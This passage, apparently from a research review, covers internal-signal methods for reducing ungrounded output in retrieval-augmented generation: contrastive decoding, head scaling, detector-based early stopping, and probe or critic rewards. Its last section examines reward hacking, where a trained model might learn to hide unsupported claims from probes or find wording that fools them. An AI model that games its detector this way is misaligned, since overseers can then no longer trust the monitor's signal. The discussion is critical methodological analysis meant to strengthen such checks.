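Suppose the model gives "1996" a probability of 0.6 and "1998" a probability of 0.4 with the bridge passage, but 0.8 and 0.2 without it. The new scores are 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 for "1996" and 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.80 for "1998", so the model now writes "1998", the grounded year. A related method masks the attention heads that retrieve information from the context and compares the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones.

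*Think Less, Know More* (2026) objects that context-aware decoding assumes the supplied information is perfectly reliable. The method can also favour text that the passage makes more likely but doesn't support, such as "free of charge".

AARF, from Sun and colleagues, intervenes only when ReDeEP's token score passes a threshold. It then strengthens the chosen copying heads (on RAGTruth, by multiplying their outputs by 5) and weakens the chosen late FFNs (by multiplying theirs by 0.2). Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers written with and without AARF, and report that AARF reduced errors to some extent.

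This is weak evidence for ReDeEP's theory of why ungrounded text appears. The prompt labelled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline", which revealed to GPT-4o which one came from the new method. The test also had no control that changed other heads and FFNs by the same amounts. ReDeEP's token score is unreliable within a single task, so AARF may often intervene at the wrong tokens.

### Stop the answer early

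*LEMON* uses its detector to stop an answer when an error seems likely. The user receives only the text before that point. If LEMON stopped the bridge answer just before "free of charge", the user would get 12 of its 15 words. The paper measures the results in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of answers that the user receives in full.
- **Token coverage** is the average share of each answer that the user receives.
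- **Selective risk** is the share of the delivered text that is ungrounded.

A stricter threshold lowers the risk but also the coverage. On question answering with Llama-2-13B, LEMON reduced the ungrounded share by more than 43% at a token coverage of 90%. At that setting, 27% of answers broke off early. This example is favourable, because LEMON's AUROC was highest for this combination of model and task.

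*LEMON* also reports the area under the curve of risk against coverage, which is roughly the average risk over all thresholds. Across six models and three tasks, the mean was 8.9 for LEMON's better version and 12.3 for token probability, where lower is better. The means were 4.3 and 8.1 for the three models whose outputs people labelled, and 13.6 and 16.5 for the three whose outputs Qwen2.5-32B labelled. Qwen2.5-32B flags too much, so its labels probably overstate the risk for those three models.

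Some of the reduction could come just from shortening the answers. Errors in RAGTruth's answers to questions are more common towards the end, so a rule that cut every answer at 90% of its length might also lower the ungrounded share. Comparing LEMON with this rule would show how much the detector adds.

Stopping takes much less computation than guided decoding, because LEMON adds little to the generation time and the model doesn't write anything after the stop. But stopping can't correct anything, and a sentence that breaks off halfway is of little use to a reader. A system could instead discard the last few tokens and try again, but that would bring back the extra computation and the limits of sampling.

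### Use internal signals as a training reward

A detector used in training adds nothing to the time the finished model needs to write an answer. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a RAG system this way. One model performs three roles, each with its own LoRA adapters. It rewrites the question, selects passages and writes the answer. All three roles receive the same reward:

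reward = F1 − 0.08 × risk

F1 here measures how closely the answer's words match a reference answer. A small neural network, the critic, computes the risk as a number from 0 to 1, using the lengths of the vectors that selected attention heads produce. Jia and colleagues trained the critic on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions without documents, and kept the critic fixed while they trained the RAG system.

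The next table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged ungrounded on RAGTruth's question-answering task. The baseline is MMOA-RAG, a similar three-role system whose reward is based on F1 alone.

| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the risk penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% |

A second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar rates for the new system (21.1% with Qwen3-8B and 24.1% with Llama-2-13B), so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

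It is less clear that the critic caused the improvement. Jia and colleagues also trained their system without the critic, but they report only how well that version's answers matched the references, not how many were ungrounded. Its F1 on RAGTruth was 44.4, lower than MMOA-RAG's 46.3, so the two systems differ in more than the penalty.

Another control shuffled the risk scores among the answers in each training batch, so the penalties kept the same sizes but no longer matched the answers. F1 was 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones. Shuffling therefore preserved about half of the F1 gain over training without the critic. Recall, the share of relevant words that the answer includes, was 43.8 without the critic, 38.2 with shuffled scores and 48.1 with the real ones. The critic's scores seem to carry some useful information, though this test doesn't measure groundedness either.

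Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a reward for long factual answers written without source documents. Their probes flag claims that are probably false, and the model, Gemma-3-12B, must keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes score the retractions and corrections. Scoring them this way is about 90 times cheaper than having Gemini 2.5 Pro check them.

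The complete system reduced false claims by 58% when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its initial text. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which reduced later errors, and 13 from resolving the flagged claims. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit didn't require training. These results concern factuality, and a similar reward for groundedness would need probes trained on different labels.

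### Does the model learn to satisfy the detector?

A serious objection to all these methods is that a detector's score is only a proxy for groundedness. A system that selects or trains for a good score may produce text that scores better without being better supported by the context.

When the system selects from several samples, drawing more of them can make this problem worse. Suppose 1% of continuations are ungrounded but score higher than any grounded one. The system will choose one of these whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 8% of the time with eight samples and 63% of the time with 100.

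Chuang and colleagues' results give some evidence that poor detectors can make outputs less faithful. Selecting with their small entailment model reduced the share of XSum summaries that were grounded from 49.0% to 44.1%. Selecting with hidden states lowered the faithfulness score for conversations from 6.08 to between 5.49 and 5.71, depending on the layer. Some of this harm may come from sampling at a fairly high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. A control that selected outputs at random would separate the effect of temperature from that of the detector, but it is missing.

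Lookback Lens improved the summaries according to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had also labelled its training data. The classifier could therefore have learned GPT-4o's labelling biases and scored well because the same model judged the results. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since Vectara's model was not trained on those labels and improved the summaries just as much. A high lookback ratio may also favour text copied from the source, which is usually grounded but can make a poor summary. Chuang and colleagues found no loss of overall quality in conversations, where the average rating stayed at 5.10, but they didn't measure quality or copying in the summaries.

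Training also risks changing the internal signals that the detector uses. If the reward comes from the hidden states of the model being trained, the model might learn to represent an unsupported claim in a way that the probe misses, while still writing it. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the new text through the original, unchanged model and applying the probes to that model's hidden states. The model in training can then raise its score only by changing what it writes, though it could still learn wording that misleads the probes.

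Jia and colleagues also keep the original model's weights fixed, but their adapters change how the attention heads compute their outputs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the adapters are active when the critic scores an answer. If they are, training could lower the risk score without making the answer better grounded. By contrast, Ridder and colleagues train RAGognizer to make ungrounded text easier to detect, so their detection loss doesn't reward the model for making such text harder to detect.

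An example from Jia and colleagues shows how a reward can conflict with groundedness. The model was asked why a Russian grand duke's wife died, and the retrieved passages didn't give a cause. It answered "not mentioned", which was faithful to the passages. But the reference answer was "stroke", and the critic gave the reply a high risk score, which Jia and colleagues count as a correct detection. If training often penalised such answers, the model would learn to guess when its documents don't contain the answer. However, the penalty is at most 0.08, so the F1 part of the reward, which also favours guessing "stroke", would probably have a larger effect.

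A good way to test the objection would be to increase the number of samples or the amount of training in stages and have people label the answers at each stage. If the detector's scores kept improving while the human labels stopped improving or got worse, the system would be exploiting the detector. Chuang and colleagues always sampled eight continuations, so their results can't show whether this would happen with more samples.
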